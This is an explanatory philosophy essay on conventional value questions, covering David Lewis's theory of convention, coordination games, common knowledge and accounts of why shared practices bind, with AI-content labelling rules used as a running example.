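# Conventional value questions: when agreement itself makes an answer correct

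## Coordination problems and David Lewis's definition of a convention

Some questions about how to act have several acceptable answers, and one becomes correct because people share it. These are called conventional value questions. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. Either side works, and someone who asks which is correct in a given country needs to know only which side other drivers there use. The question concerns value because it is about what one ought to do, and it is conventional in a sense that goes back to the American philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*.

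Labelling AI-generated content can also be a coordination problem. A newspaper that wants readers to know an AI system made a picture has to choose a sign for this. Many software makers mark their AI products with a cluster of sparkles, but Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) notes that sparkles do not always tell people what exactly the AI generated. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers them an optional icon in three variants. China has had a mandatory standard in force since September 2025, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates into English. Under that standard, a label in words must combine "artificial intelligence" or "AI"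 with "generated" or "synthesised". For sound, a provider may instead use the rhythm short long short short, which is Morse code for "AI". Nothing about a picture or recording makes one of these signs the correct one, but readers need a sign to mean the same thing from one page to the next.

Four marks together pick out a conventional value question:

1. Several answers are acceptable. Any of them would serve if people took it up.
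2. Sharing one matters. People do worse when each follows a different answer.
3. Nothing requires any one of them beforehand. The reasons that hold before people settle on an answer do not single one out.
4. The shared answer is right because people share it. Had they settled on another, that other one would be right.

Many questions have only some of these marks. People can prefer different flavours of ice cream without harm, so they don't need to agree. Two ways of dividing an estate might both keep the peace in a family, but if the will names one, the heirs have a reason to choose it before they agree on anything. A whole village may agree that a mushroom is safe to eat and still be poisoned. The CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* notes that using the icon is optional under European law, while the duty to label is not. Choosing an icon looks like choosing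 which side of the road to drive on, but whether to tell readers at all may be a different sort of question.

### Coordination problems

Lewis's theory starts from a kind of situation that the economist Thomas Schelling had described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people, A and B, want to have dinner together and cannot reach each other beforehand. There are two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. Neither of them cares which, so long as they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets the case out as a payoff table, in which each cell gives first what A gets and then what B gets:

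| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem, meaning that people do best by matching their actions or fitting them together, and more than one way of doing so would work. What A should do depends entirely on what A expects B to do, and the same goes for B, so thinking about the restaurants will not help either of them.

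In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, the two cells where A and B meet are called Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody can gain by switching alone. If both are headed for Luigi's, A would only lose by going to Fabio's. Lewis needed a stricter concept, the coordination equilibrium, in which nobody would be better off if any one person switched, whether that person is oneself or someone else. When two shops are in a price war, neither gains by raising its prices alone, so the low prices are a Nash equilibrium. They are not a coordination equilibrium, because each owner would be better off if the other raised prices. Meeting at Luigi's meets Lewis's stricter condition because A wants B to come as much as A wants to be there.

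People can coordinate without doing the same thing. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone retell several of Lewis's examples. When a telephone call drops, one person must ring back and the other must wait; in Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, the rule was that the original caller rang back. A search party does best when its members look in different places. Signals are another example. In the legend of Paul Revere, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if by sea, and Revere prepares accordingly. The reverse code would have worked just as well, as long as both men used it.

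A label on AI-made pictures is a signal of this type. The publisher knows how the picture was made and the reader does not, and a mark in the corner helps only if both attach the same meaning to it. The comparison holds to the extent that the publisher wants the reader to know, as the sexton wanted Revere to know, because a publisher who would rather hide how the picture was made has no coordination problem with the reader.

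People often want to coordinate and still disagree about where. Let A prefer Luigi's and B prefer Fabio's, with each still preferring any shared dinner to eating alone:

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is an impure coordination problem. Both meeting places are still coordination equilibria, since neither diner would gain if either one went elsewhere alone. But one diner always does better than the other, so fairness is now relevant to the choice.

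In another equilibrium, both choose partly at random and do equally well. If B goes to Luigi's with probability *q*, A gets on average 2*q* from Luigi's and 1 − *q* from Fabio's, and so is indifferent when *q* is one third. By the same reasoning, A goes to Luigi's with probability two thirds. They then meet only four times in nine, and each averages 2/3, less than the 1 that each would get from always meeting at the restaurant they like less. If they instead both watch a single coin, and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and each averages 3/2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light coordinates drivers at a crossing in the same way. A signal that both sides see can therefore remove much of the unfairness while keeping the benefit of coordination.

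### Lewis's definition, tested on the road

Lewis took a population, a situation that keeps recurring among its members, and a regularity in how they behave in it. The regularity is a convention if five conditions hold in every instance of the situation, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they hold. In paraphrase, with drivers in the United States as the test:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. American drivers keep to the right. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions, so that one drunk driver on the wrong side does not abolish the convention.
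2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver who takes a blind bend at speed is relying on exactly this.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. Drivers are more or less indifferent between everybody on the right and everybody on the left, and they rank both far above a mixture.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. When all the others keep right, a driver wants to keep right herself, and if the one exception is somebody else, she wants him to keep right too.
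5. There is some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, and which everyone would prefer everyone to follow provided that at least all but one did. Keeping left passes.

The last condition expresses the idea that conventions are arbitrary, which is why eating, sleeping and breathing are not conventions although everybody does them. The fourth condition excludes the price war.

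The impure dinner does not clearly meet the third condition, because A and B rank the two meeting places in opposite orders. Their preferences are "approximately the same" only on a generous reading of that phrase, which Lewis seems to have intended. In Lepore and Stone's account, he defined coordination problems as situations in which coincidence of interest "predominates", and one of his examples was the dropped telephone call, where each person would rather the other paid. Mild disagreement about which solution is best therefore does not disqualify a convention, though Lewis left vague how much disagreement would.

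Lewis's conditions cover much of what the four marks of a conventional value question describe. His fifth condition corresponds to there being several acceptable answers, and his fourth to the importance of sharing one. But Lewis was defining when a group *has* a convention, and his definition does not use the word "right" in its moral sense. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, among others, has criticized this omission.

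### Common knowledge

Lewis's definition requires common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with a class whose instructor, Peter, is going to be late. Each student knows this but may think she is the only one who does. Then a student says aloud that Peter will be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but now everyone knows that everyone knows he will be late, everyone knows that too, and so on without end.

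Common knowledge matters even when people are choosing where to have dinner or which side of the road to drive on, because each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose A is inclined towards Luigi's. A should go there only if A is fairly confident that B will, and B will go only if B is fairly confident that A will. So A has to have a view about B's view of A, then about B's view of A's view of B, and so on, with no natural stopping point. If it is common knowledge that both will be at Luigi's, all of these questions are settled.

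Lewis recognized that nobody holds an infinite series of beliefs about what others believe, so he looked for a public fact that would generate the series. Everyone must know this fact, and anyone who knows it must be able to infer from it both that everyone knows it and what people are going to do. For drivers, traffic visibly keeping to the right is such a fact. If people also know that they share the same background and draw conclusions in the same way, each can infer that the others infer what she infers, and so on without limit. Lewis added that these further steps in the series are only reasons to believe, which a person could turn into beliefs if needed. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what a group takes for granted in this way may be false.

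Critics including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have argued that the common knowledge condition is too demanding. Models in which people copy whatever seems to work for others, without reasoning about each other's reasoning, also end in stable, shared behaviour. Common knowledge is therefore probably a very good support for a convention, but not a necessary one. It does explain the purpose of an official icon for AI-made content, even if the icon is no better drawn than its rivals. Like the remark about Peter, publishing the icon can let each person who adopts it expect that others know it too.

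### How a convention starts without an agreement

In ordinary speech, a convention is something people agree on. Lewis's definition does not mention agreement, and he had two old arguments for leaving it out. David Hume, in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), described two men rowing a boat. They must pull in time or the boat goes nowhere, and they reach a common stroke by making small adjustments to each other, with no promise and usually no discussion. Lepore and Stone add that, within limits, the speed of the stroke does not matter. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1921 that it is absurd to picture "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to settle what to call a cow, since they would have needed a language to hold the debate. If language rests on convention, then some conventions arose without anybody agreeing to them.

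People can coordinate without agreeing beforehand when one option is salient, meaning that it stands out. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Thousands of other places and times would have worked equally well, but this one came to mind, and people guessed that it would come to the other person's mind too. Lewis uses salience to explain how conventions begin. The first time people face a coordination problem, they do whatever occurs to them, and some may succeed by luck or because one option stands out. The next time, that option stands out because it worked before, which is what precedent means here. As precedent accumulates, people come to expect others to conform, which gives each of them a reason to conform and so adds to the precedent.

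Several philosophers think this account relies too heavily on salience. Gilbert objected that an option's standing out gives me no reason to choose it unless I can assume that others will choose it for that reason. Brian Skyrms replied to Lewis with models in which signalling systems emerge without salience, and which system wins depends on where the population happened to start. *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that this process can be quick: small groups playing a version of the lantern game soon developed shared meanings for the signals without any explicit agreement. The economist Robert Sugden, though, has pointed out that precedent always fits more than one rule. Drivers who kept right from Monday to Friday have followed both "keep right" and "keep right on weekdays", and they need a shared sense of which pattern is the natural one to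 drive safely on Saturday. That shared sense is very close to what Lewis meant by salience, so it is hard to see how to do without salience altogether.

Agreement and authority still matter in Lewis's theory, as one way among others to make an option stand out. China's standard and the European icon both work this way. But an official act does not complete a convention, which on Lewis's definition exists once people conform and expect each other to. In Europe, the letters "AI" are the only compulsory element of the label, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), and publishers may use equivalent designs of their own. An advertiser with several agencies could therefore end up with different marks, all of them lawful.

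### The version of 1975

Lewis revised the definition in a later paper, "Languages and Language". He wanted to say that a population speaks a language when it has a convention of being truthful in that language and trusting others to be. Trusting someone means coming to believe what she says. But the 1969 definition covered only regularities of action, which people keep up because of their preferences. Believing is hardly an action, and people do not ordinarily believe things because they would prefer to.

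The new version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its clauses, still requires that people generally conform, that they expect general conformity, that an alternative exists, and that people know all this. People must also still prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity, but they no longer need to have approximately the same preferences over every combination of actions. The new version adds that the belief that others conform gives each person a reason to conform. This reason may be practical (a ground for acting) or epistemic (a ground for believing).

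This version of the definition is more useful for questions of value because it includes the step from "others do this" to "so I have a reason to", which conventional value questions depend on. But a person can have a reason to go along with a practice that is bad, all things considered, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a practice is good.

### Conflict, ignorance and degree

Lewis's account remains the usual starting point, and *Convention for One*, a recent note in the same tradition, describes it as arguably still the received view. Three criticisms of Lewis's account matter for deciding which questions count as conventional.

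Sugden argued that conventions also arise where interests conflict. His example uses a game called Hawk-Dove. Two people come upon something worth 2. Each can insist on having it (Hawk) or be ready to share or give way (Dove):

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A fight must leave each fighter worse off than giving way would, hence the −1. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ½ for each in that cell, but then Hawk would be the better choice whatever the other player did, and no one would ever yield.) If people follow the rule "if you already hold the thing, play Hawk; if not, play Dove", nobody gains by being the only one to break it. The opposite rule, under which the holder always gives way to the newcomer, would be just as self-sustaining, so the first rule is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. But it fails his fourth condition,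 because the person who gives way would be better off if the holder broke the rule and shared. Sugden concluded that the condition should be dropped, and that property began with conventions much like this one.

How much a person benefits from the possession rule depends on how often she arrives first. Without any rule, in the symmetric equilibrium everyone plays Hawk half the time and averages ½. Under the rule, a person gets 2 when holding and 0 when not, so someone who arrives first half the time averages 1, but someone who arrives first less than a quarter of the time averages less than ½. She will still follow the rule, because in any single encounter she does better by giving way to the holder than by fighting. The stability of a practice is therefore weak evidence that everyone under it has reason to be glad of it.

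In 1975 Tyler Burge objected to Lewis's requirement that people have common knowledge of an alternative to their convention. He imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. They lack the knowledge Lewis required, but surely their words are as conventional as anyone else's. For Burge, the arbitrariness lies in the "logic of the situation" and not in what people believe, because the practice arose by historical accident, and with about the same effort people could have learned a different one that would have served much the same purpose. This seems right, and it means that a community's beliefs don't settle whether a question has just one acceptable answer. Its members could be wrong in thinking that their way is the only proper one, or in feeling that the matter is "just convention".

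Seumas Miller doubted whether a convention needs an alternative at all. In a stag hunt, each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, nothing for hunting stag alone, and 1 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. Because a hare hunter has no reason to care what the other does, hunting hare fails Lewis's fifth condition. Joint stag hunting therefore has no proper alternative and cannot be a Lewis convention, though Miller thinks it plainly could be a convention. He may be right about the common use of the word, but the choice of prey would still not be a conventional value question, because hunting stag together is better for everybody from the start.

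The stag hunt suggests that the line between conventional and non-conventional solutions is not sharp. In *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, Gasparri (2023) reports a growing consensus that conventions come in degrees, and credits Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman (2019) with three scales on which one convention can be more natural, and so less arbitrary, than another. Quality is how well a convention rewards the people who follow it, stability is how many people would have to deviate before it collapsed, and availability is how likely it was to emerge. Grand Central at noon scores no higher than other meeting points on quality, but very high on availability.

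O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, turned the last of these scales into a number. Take a game like the first dinner, except that meeting at Fabio's pays *x* instead of 1. Lewis's conditions hold whether *x* is 1 or 100, at least on paper; he replied to such cases that people could never come to expect each other to settle on a badly inferior option. O'Connor thinks it more sensible to say that the choice becomes less and less arbitrary as *x* grows. To measure this she imagines a population whose members copy those who do well. If *x* is 1, whichever restaurant starts with more than half the people takes over. If *x* is 50, Luigi's takes over only when more than about 98 per cent start there. Treat those shares as the chances of each outcome, *p*, and apply the formula for information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

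H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The result is the average surprise, in bits, at learning which outcome came about. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, chances of 2 and 98 per cent give about 0.14, and an outcome that was certain gives 0. On O'Connor's view, conventionality disappears only at 0, so almost everything is at least a little conventional.

O'Connor also applied the formula to data on actual societies. Among 402 languages, 45 per cent put the subject first, then the object, then the verb, and 42 per cent use the English order of subject, verb, object. Of the other four orders, three are rare and one is absent. The formula gives this distribution 1.57 bits, compared with a maximum of 2.59 if all six orders were equally common. In data on 185 cultures, only men hunt large aquatic animals (0 bits), while men make leather goods in some societies and women do in others, almost equally often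 (0.99 bits). O'Connor acknowledges that these figures depend on how one lists the options and estimates their chances, and that there is no neutral way of doing either.

Her number has a further limit, which matters more for questions of value. It measures how easily things could have turned out otherwise, not how acceptable the other outcomes would have been. The leather-goods figure shows that either division of the work can arise, but not that either is fair to the people who do the work. Even if a cruel custom had an excellent chance of catching on, that would not make it an acceptable answer.

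With that caution, the choice of a sign for AI-made content can be seen as arbitrary to a degree. Some signs are better than others before anyone has adopted them. The CADE Project reports that in the European Commission's own tests of its icon, recognition improved when a word such as "modified" stood beside it. The letters "AI" are a more obvious choice than sparkles, and both the European and Chinese rules use them. The icon's shape and its position in the picture are more arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. The Chinese rhythm for audio is also more arbitrary, because a listener who doesn't know Morse code hears four beeps and has to learn from other people what they mean.

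## How a shared practice can make an answer right

Once enough listeners take four beeps to mean "AI", their agreement makes that the correct meaning. People can also agree that a man robbed a bank, or that their town should build a bridge, but their agreement does not make him a robber or the bridge a good idea.

### Evidence, authority and making it so

A jury's agreement is evidence about whether the defendant robbed the bank, but it can't change whether the defendant did it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how such evidence can get stronger as the group grows. If eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and decide independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 people, the figure is about 98 per cent. The calculation assumes independence, so a juror who votes to convict because the others are doing so adds no evidence.

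A vote authorizes a decision. Suppose a town votes to build its bridge by the mill instead of by the ferry. The council may now build there, and people who voted for the ferry site should pay their share. They can still say the ferry site was better, and they may be correct.

The answer to a conventional question is correct because people share it. In Britain, driving on the left is correct because drivers there keep left. They don't think the majority has discovered something about the left, or that they are putting up with a policy that may be mistaken. A convention depends on people copying one another, though the same copying would spoil a jury's verdict.

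Sweden's switch to driving on the right involved both a vote and a convention. In 1963 parliament voted for the change, although 83 per cent of voters had rejected it in a referendum eight years earlier. The vote authorized the switch, but critics could still reasonably call it a waste of money. The left remained the correct side through the evening of 2 September 1967, and by the next morning the right was correct for everyone, including the critics.

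The philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure that produces it, and whether some procedure is sure to meet that standard. Dividing a cake has both, because equal slices are fair and a person who cuts the cake but takes the last slice will cut it equally. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial has a standard, which is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no rules of evidence always achieve it. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. He put majority voting on laws in the same category, since even the best constitution can produce an unjust law.

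Rawls used gambling as an example of pure procedural justice. Suppose ten people sit down with £100 each and bet on coin tosses at even odds, and by midnight one of them has £700. Nobody could have said beforehand who ought to end up with what, yet the distribution is fair because it came about through fair bets. This holds only if people entered the bets freely, nobody cheated, and the bets actually took place. It would not be fair to hand a player £700 just because she could have won it.

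As in the gamblers' case, there is no independent standard for a convention to meet, and the convention must actually exist. Fabio's does not become the right restaurant because the two diners might have settled on it. But a gambler keeps her winnings because of how she got them, whereas most conventions did not arise from a fair procedure. The carters who first kept left may have done so by consent, by accident, or by forcing others off the road. This makes no difference to a driver today, because what matters is that people now conform. History matters more in an impure coordination problem, where any solution favors one side. If the two diners follow the same coin toss, they have used a fair procedure in Rawls's sense, and the one who gets her second choice has no complaint.

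A losing gambler has to pay up because the bets were fair. In general, no similar fact explains why a driver has to keep left, and the fact that everyone does something is not usually much of a reason to do it.

### Are conventions already norms?

Lewis thought that his definition of a convention already implied an "ought". When a group has a convention, a member deciding whether to conform usually has reason to believe that conforming will suit her own preferences and most other people's, and that the others have reason to expect it of her. These are presumptive reasons why she ought to conform. The others know this too, so if she does not conform, they will be surprised and will probably explain her conduct in some discreditable way. They will reproach her and trust her less. Lewis concluded that any convention is also a socially enforced norm.

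The philosophers Nicholas Southwood and Lina Eriksson disagree, arguing in *Norms and Conventions* (2011) that a convention can exist without a social norm. They define a social norm as a requirement that a significant part of a group accepts. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, they hold that accepting a requirement includes being ready to criticize people who break it and regarding such criticism as legitimate. In their example, some friends have lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. Another inn or time would have done as well, each goes because the others go, and all of this is common knowledge, so Lewis's conditions hold. But the friends loathe obligations and enjoy the lunches only because they all understand that nobody has to come. If anyone started to feel bound, the lunches would stop, so the convention lasts only as long as no norm accompanies it.

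A norm can also exist without a convention. Southwood and Eriksson imagine a country where everyone accepts that one must not urinate in swimming pools, but a great many people secretly do. Similarly, a family may all agree that one must write thank-you notes, and think badly of relatives who don't, yet write hardly any. People also don't have to want what a norm requires. Australians might all privately prefer that everyone go naked on the beach, yet accept that nobody may. On this view, conventions help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable by giving them a recognized right to demand things of one another.

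A group often has both a shared practice and a norm requiring it. Oxford dons pass the port to the left, and they also accept that one must. They think the rule is justified partly because this is how dons do it. Southwood elsewhere uses this kind of justification to distinguish conventional judgements from moral ones. Such a norm depends on a practice but is distinct from it.

The lunch at Imelda's Inn is contrived, but more ordinary cases point the same way. Verbeek (2008) observes in *Conventions and Moral Norms* that even if the convention is to mark dangerous chemicals with a skull on a yellow sticker, someone who writes POISON on the bottle in luminous letters need not expect reproach. The same goes for a publisher who writes "made with AI" under a picture instead of using the European icon. People have no reason to reproach a departure from convention that does no harm.

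Conventions often turn into norms, and Southwood and Eriksson describe several ways this happens. Once drivers have settled on the left, driving on the right comes to mean deliberately risking a crash. Someone who takes part in a practice for long enough may tacitly consent to other people's expectations of her. People come to rely on the practice and plan around it. And sometimes an act with no meaning of its own, such as wearing black at a funeral, acquires one through familiarity. Risk, consent and reliance might give someone a real obligation. Familiarity only explains why people feel that they have one, and people have felt bound by terrible rules. So a group's acceptance of a norm doesn't settle whether anyone ought to follow it.

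### A prior principle and a social fact

The most economical account of why people ought to follow a shared practice needs no special obligation to follow practices:

1. Nobody may needlessly endanger other people.
2. In this country, other drivers keep left.
3. Where other drivers keep left, driving on the right needlessly endangers them.
4. So a driver in this country must keep left.

The first premise is true whatever anyone accepts. Only the second depends on what people do, and if they all changed sides, the conclusion would change too. On this account, agreement makes an answer correct by changing the circumstances to which a principle applies, much as high tide makes noon the right time to launch a boat.

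Other principles can take the place of the first premise. In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, the philosopher Laura Valentini (2024) suggests that the duty to honour legitimate expectations might explain why one should tip where tipping is usual, and that the duty not to free-ride on other people's efforts might explain why one should pay taxes. She calls this the deflationary view, because on this view the norm has no moral force of its own.

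Some followers of Lewis have been more ambitious and have tried to explain the principles themselves as conventions. Bruno Verbeek uses David Hume's example of two farmers who could each help the other with the harvest. If both help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. A farmer who helps and gets no help in return ends up with 0, and the other gets 3. In a single season it pays to refuse, whatever the neighbour does. But suppose that after every season there is a probability *p* that the two will face the same choice again, and that the neighbour helps first and afterwards does whatever was done to him. Always helping him is worth

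2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*)

and always refusing is worth

3 + *p* + *p*² + … = 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Helping is worth more when *p* is greater than one half. (Verbeek puts the threshold at one third, but these payoffs give one half.) People make mistakes, so he adds a rule for making amends. A farmer who wrongly fails to help loses his good standing and recovers it by helping for one season without return. The rule could instead require *r* seasons. The farmer would then get 0 for *r* seasons and 2 in every season after that, compared with 1 a season for a lifetime of mutual refusal, so making amends is better for him when *p*^*r* is greater than one half. If *p* is 0.9, any requirement from one season to six is stable, and nothing about harvests favours three seasons over four. A rule of never helping anyone is also stable.

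Verbeek considers the most fundamental complaint against treating moral norms as conventions to be that it makes them contingent. If the farmers help each other only because their community happened to settle on helping, it seems a community might as easily have settled on a different rule about murder. Verbeek replies that the contingency has limits. A word of 26 syllables for a cat would be an inferior convention, and so would meeting in New Jersey when two people lose each other in New York. Even the ban on murder has parts that vary, such as who counts as innocent and whether voluntary euthanasia is an exception. He also considers whether moral reasons could make one outcome stand out, so that people settle on it. He finds that if moral reasons favour an outcome before anyone coordinates, there was no coordination problem, and if they do not, the rule is contingent after all. He concludes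 that Lewis's theory can show why an individual should comply with an existing convention, but not that the convention itself is justified.

Contingency is expected in conventional value questions, and it is not a problem, because nothing favours one answer to them beforehand. The number of seasons a farmer must spend making amends can be contingent as harmlessly as the side of the road people drive on. Whether neighbours should help each other at all is a different matter, but the deflationary view puts that question in the first premise, so no convention has to answer it.

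Valentini has a different worry, that the deflationary view misses some wrongs. Her *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* describes her father-in-law, Jürgen, stopping at a red light in a village late at night, though he could see that there was no car, person or camera in any direction. Driving on would have endangered nobody, so the third premise fails and the argument gives him no duty to stop. In another case, a family called Rossi use their neighbours' barbecue at a campsite while the neighbours are out for the day, then clean it and put it back. Nobody is worse off and nobody finds out, but the Rossis seem to have done something wrong. A rule that allowed harmless borrowing would also have been acceptable, so if they did wrong, it seems to be because of the rule that people there actually have.

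The red light is weak evidence, as Valentini admits, because most southern Italians would see nothing wrong in driving on. The barbecue is harder to explain away. A defender of the deflationary view could say that the Rossis put someone else's things at risk without asking, but if we change the story to remove the risk, we still feel that they should have asked.

### Determinatio

An older account can deal with the barbecue. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, distinguished two ways in which human laws derive from moral principles. Some follow as conclusions do from premises, as "do not kill" follows from "do no harm". Others make a general principle specific. It follows from moral principle that wrongdoers deserve punishment, but not that a thief should get two years and not three. Aquinas called this second way *determinatio*, and compared it to a builder's work in giving a house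 one particular shape. The legal philosopher John Finnis revived the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). An architect who has to design a maternity hospital, to use an example of his, cannot make the doors a foot high, but nothing in the commission fixes their height to the inch. The argument runs:

1. People who live together need some rule on a certain matter, such as traffic or property, and practical reason requires them to have one.
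2. Several rules would be reasonable, and reasoning alone cannot pick one of them.
3. Someone with the authority to choose, or a settled custom, has picked one of the reasonable rules.
4. So that rule binds people, with the force of the requirement in the first premise.

On this account, agreement settles the part of a principle that reasoning leaves open. The rest is right whatever people accept. For example, people should respect each other's belongings regardless of what anyone has agreed. But whether that includes asking before a harmless use is open until a community's law or custom settles it, as it had in the Rossis' community.

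The political theorist George Klosko arrives at nearly the same structure without relying on natural law. In *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, Klosko (2024) defends a "modified" deflationary view in which the state fixes what people must do and the underlying principles provide all the moral force. People disagree about what exactly counts as assault or as property, so a large society needs one specification. Complying with it involves what he calls an epistemic sacrifice, in which citizens set aside their own views about what the rule should be. This explains why a driver might feel she should stop at the empty junction even though she sees no danger. Traffic law is supposed to spare drivers from judging each junction for themselves. Klosko thinks her obligation is limited, and it would probably give way if she were taking an accident victim to hospital.

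It remains doubtful whether a principle that supports having a rule also supports following it when doing so does no good. The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt thinks that justifying a rule is separate from justifying an act under it, and illustrates this with football in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024). The offside rule exists because it makes the game livelier, but a referee disallows an offside goal because it was offside, even if allowing it would have saved a dull match. If traffic and property work the same way, Jürgen had to stop and the Rossis had to ask. Those who think a rule matters only for the good it does on each occasion will reject this conclusion and find the first premise too weak to support the fourth.

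Determinatio also allows for a choice that nobody follows. If a government ordered drivers to keep right and everyone stayed on the left, a conscientious driver would stay on the left too. Finnis allowed for this by making authority depend largely on whether people will go along with what someone lays down. So an official act can complete a principle only if people follow it.

### Joint commitment

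Margaret Gilbert, who criticized Lewis for leaving the "ought" out of his definition, starts from a feature of small groups. Two people are out for a walk together, and one of them strides ahead without a word. The other may call him back, and can complain that he is not keeping to what they are doing, even though neither of them promised anything. Gilbert explains social rules in the same way:

1. The members of a group express their readiness to commit themselves, together, to accepting a rule as a body.
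2. When this readiness is common knowledge among them, they are jointly committed.
3. No member can cancel a joint commitment alone, and each has a right against every other member that he or she conform.
4. So each member owes it to the others to follow the rule.

In this case, agreement in nearly the ordinary sense makes an answer correct, because the members have bound themselves to one another. The account also gives the right result for the lunches at Imelda's Inn. The friends there have made clear to each other that they are not committing themselves, so nobody owes it to the others to turn up.

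The account works less well for large populations. Valentini supports the British practice of queuing and knows that many others do, but if someone in a queue accused her of violating "our joint commitment", she would not know what commitment they meant. The third premise also implies that a queue-jumper wrongs everyone in the country who upholds the rule. She imagines accidentally jumping a bus queue in an English village and then apologizing to the passers-by as well as to the people waiting. Gilbert has said that in a large society people can express their readiness gradually, through how they behave and what they see others doing. That may be enough for residents, but a tourist who has just driven off the ferry at Dover has to keep left even though she has not joined any commitment.

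Gilbert's obligations are not moral ones, which is another difficulty for using joint commitment to explain when an answer is *right*. As Valentini notes, a member of a Mafia-style organization has a real obligation of joint commitment on this theory, though moral demands outweigh it. The obligation exists whether or not the rule was ever acceptable.

### Respect for people's commitments

Valentini also bases obligations on commitments, but on the personal commitments of individuals, and she has a moral principle do the binding. Her argument, with the conditions as she now states them, is:

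1. Everyone has a duty to respect other people's commitments, provided that these are authentic and morally permissible and that respecting them is not too costly.
2. A norm exists in a place because enough people there are committed to its serving as a general standard of behaviour.
3. Someone who breaks the norm fails to respect their commitments.
4. So, on the same conditions, everyone to whom the norm applies has a duty to follow it.

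The duty is *pro tanto*, which means that weightier considerations can override it. A commitment is an intention that persists even when it is inconvenient, so people who support queuing only when it benefits them are not committed to it. A commitment is authentic if people would hold to it on reflection and without the threat of sanctions, and it calls for more respect the more central it is to their lives. Valentini gives the example of entering a Hindu temple in brand-new shoes that have never touched the street. Taking them off would not serve hygiene, safety or fair play, but she thinks she should do so out of respect for the people whose rule it is.

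On this account, an answer becomes right because people care about it. It need not coordinate anyone, so the account covers different cases from Lewis's. Most Italians eat pasta for lunch or dinner, but nobody thinks they have to, so visitors have no obligation to do the same. A family's rule about thank-you notes might bind a new daughter-in-law even if few in the family follow it. The account adds little to explaining why people should drive on the left, since the duty not to kill people would be enough without it. The account fits manners best, where outsiders often sense that they should follow a custom even though they do not see its point.

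Nieswandt doubts that the duty in the first premise exists. Suppose a neighbour parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag, and has leafleted every house asking passers-by to stand to attention. His commitment is sincere and harmless, and standing still for a moment takes almost no effort. Nieswandt thinks that nobody has even a weak duty to do it, and that any reason to do it would be the neighbour's happiness. She also asks why, on Valentini's principle, it should matter whether a commitment belongs to a social practice. If commitments create duties, one man's should do so as well as a nation's. She thinks that a shared practice can create duties and a single person's convictions cannot, but if so, the duties come from something about the sharing that is not part of the principle. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how *agreement* makes an answer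 right, because on Valentini's principle more supporters make only a difference of degree, by adding commitments to respect.

She also finds the conditions too loose to guide anyone. Standing for the national anthem takes a couple of minutes and no effort, but it may be very costly to a pacifist who regards the ceremony as a celebration of war. The theory does not settle which of these costs counts. Valentini lets readers supply their own standards of authenticity, permissibility and cost, and in her book she calls a similar openness "a feature, not a bug". That is a fair defence of leaving permissibility open, since most theories of obligation have to borrow some view about what is permissible. It is less convincing for cost, because people often disagree about whether a custom is too burdensome for an outsider.

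Klosko objects that the duty is too weak to explain obedience to law. Governments can require people to give up much of their income and, in wartime, their lives, but a duty that lapses when it becomes too costly cannot support such demands. Klosko also thinks that when people ask why they should pay taxes, they have in mind what the taxes pay for, and hardly their neighbours' commitment to the tax code. Valentini accepts that the duty is weak. In her book she compares the duty to obey the law, taken by itself, to the duty to queue for a bus, and suggests that writers who find it weightier have surreptitiously added independent moral reasons, such as the wrongness of assault. Klosko thinks this concedes his point, because the independent reasons then provide almost all of the reason to obey, as they do on the deflationary view. Later that year Valentini (2024), in *Response to My Critics*,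 returned to the plausibility of her principle and the grounds of political obligation. She also discussed whether the force of social norms is mainly moral or of some other type.

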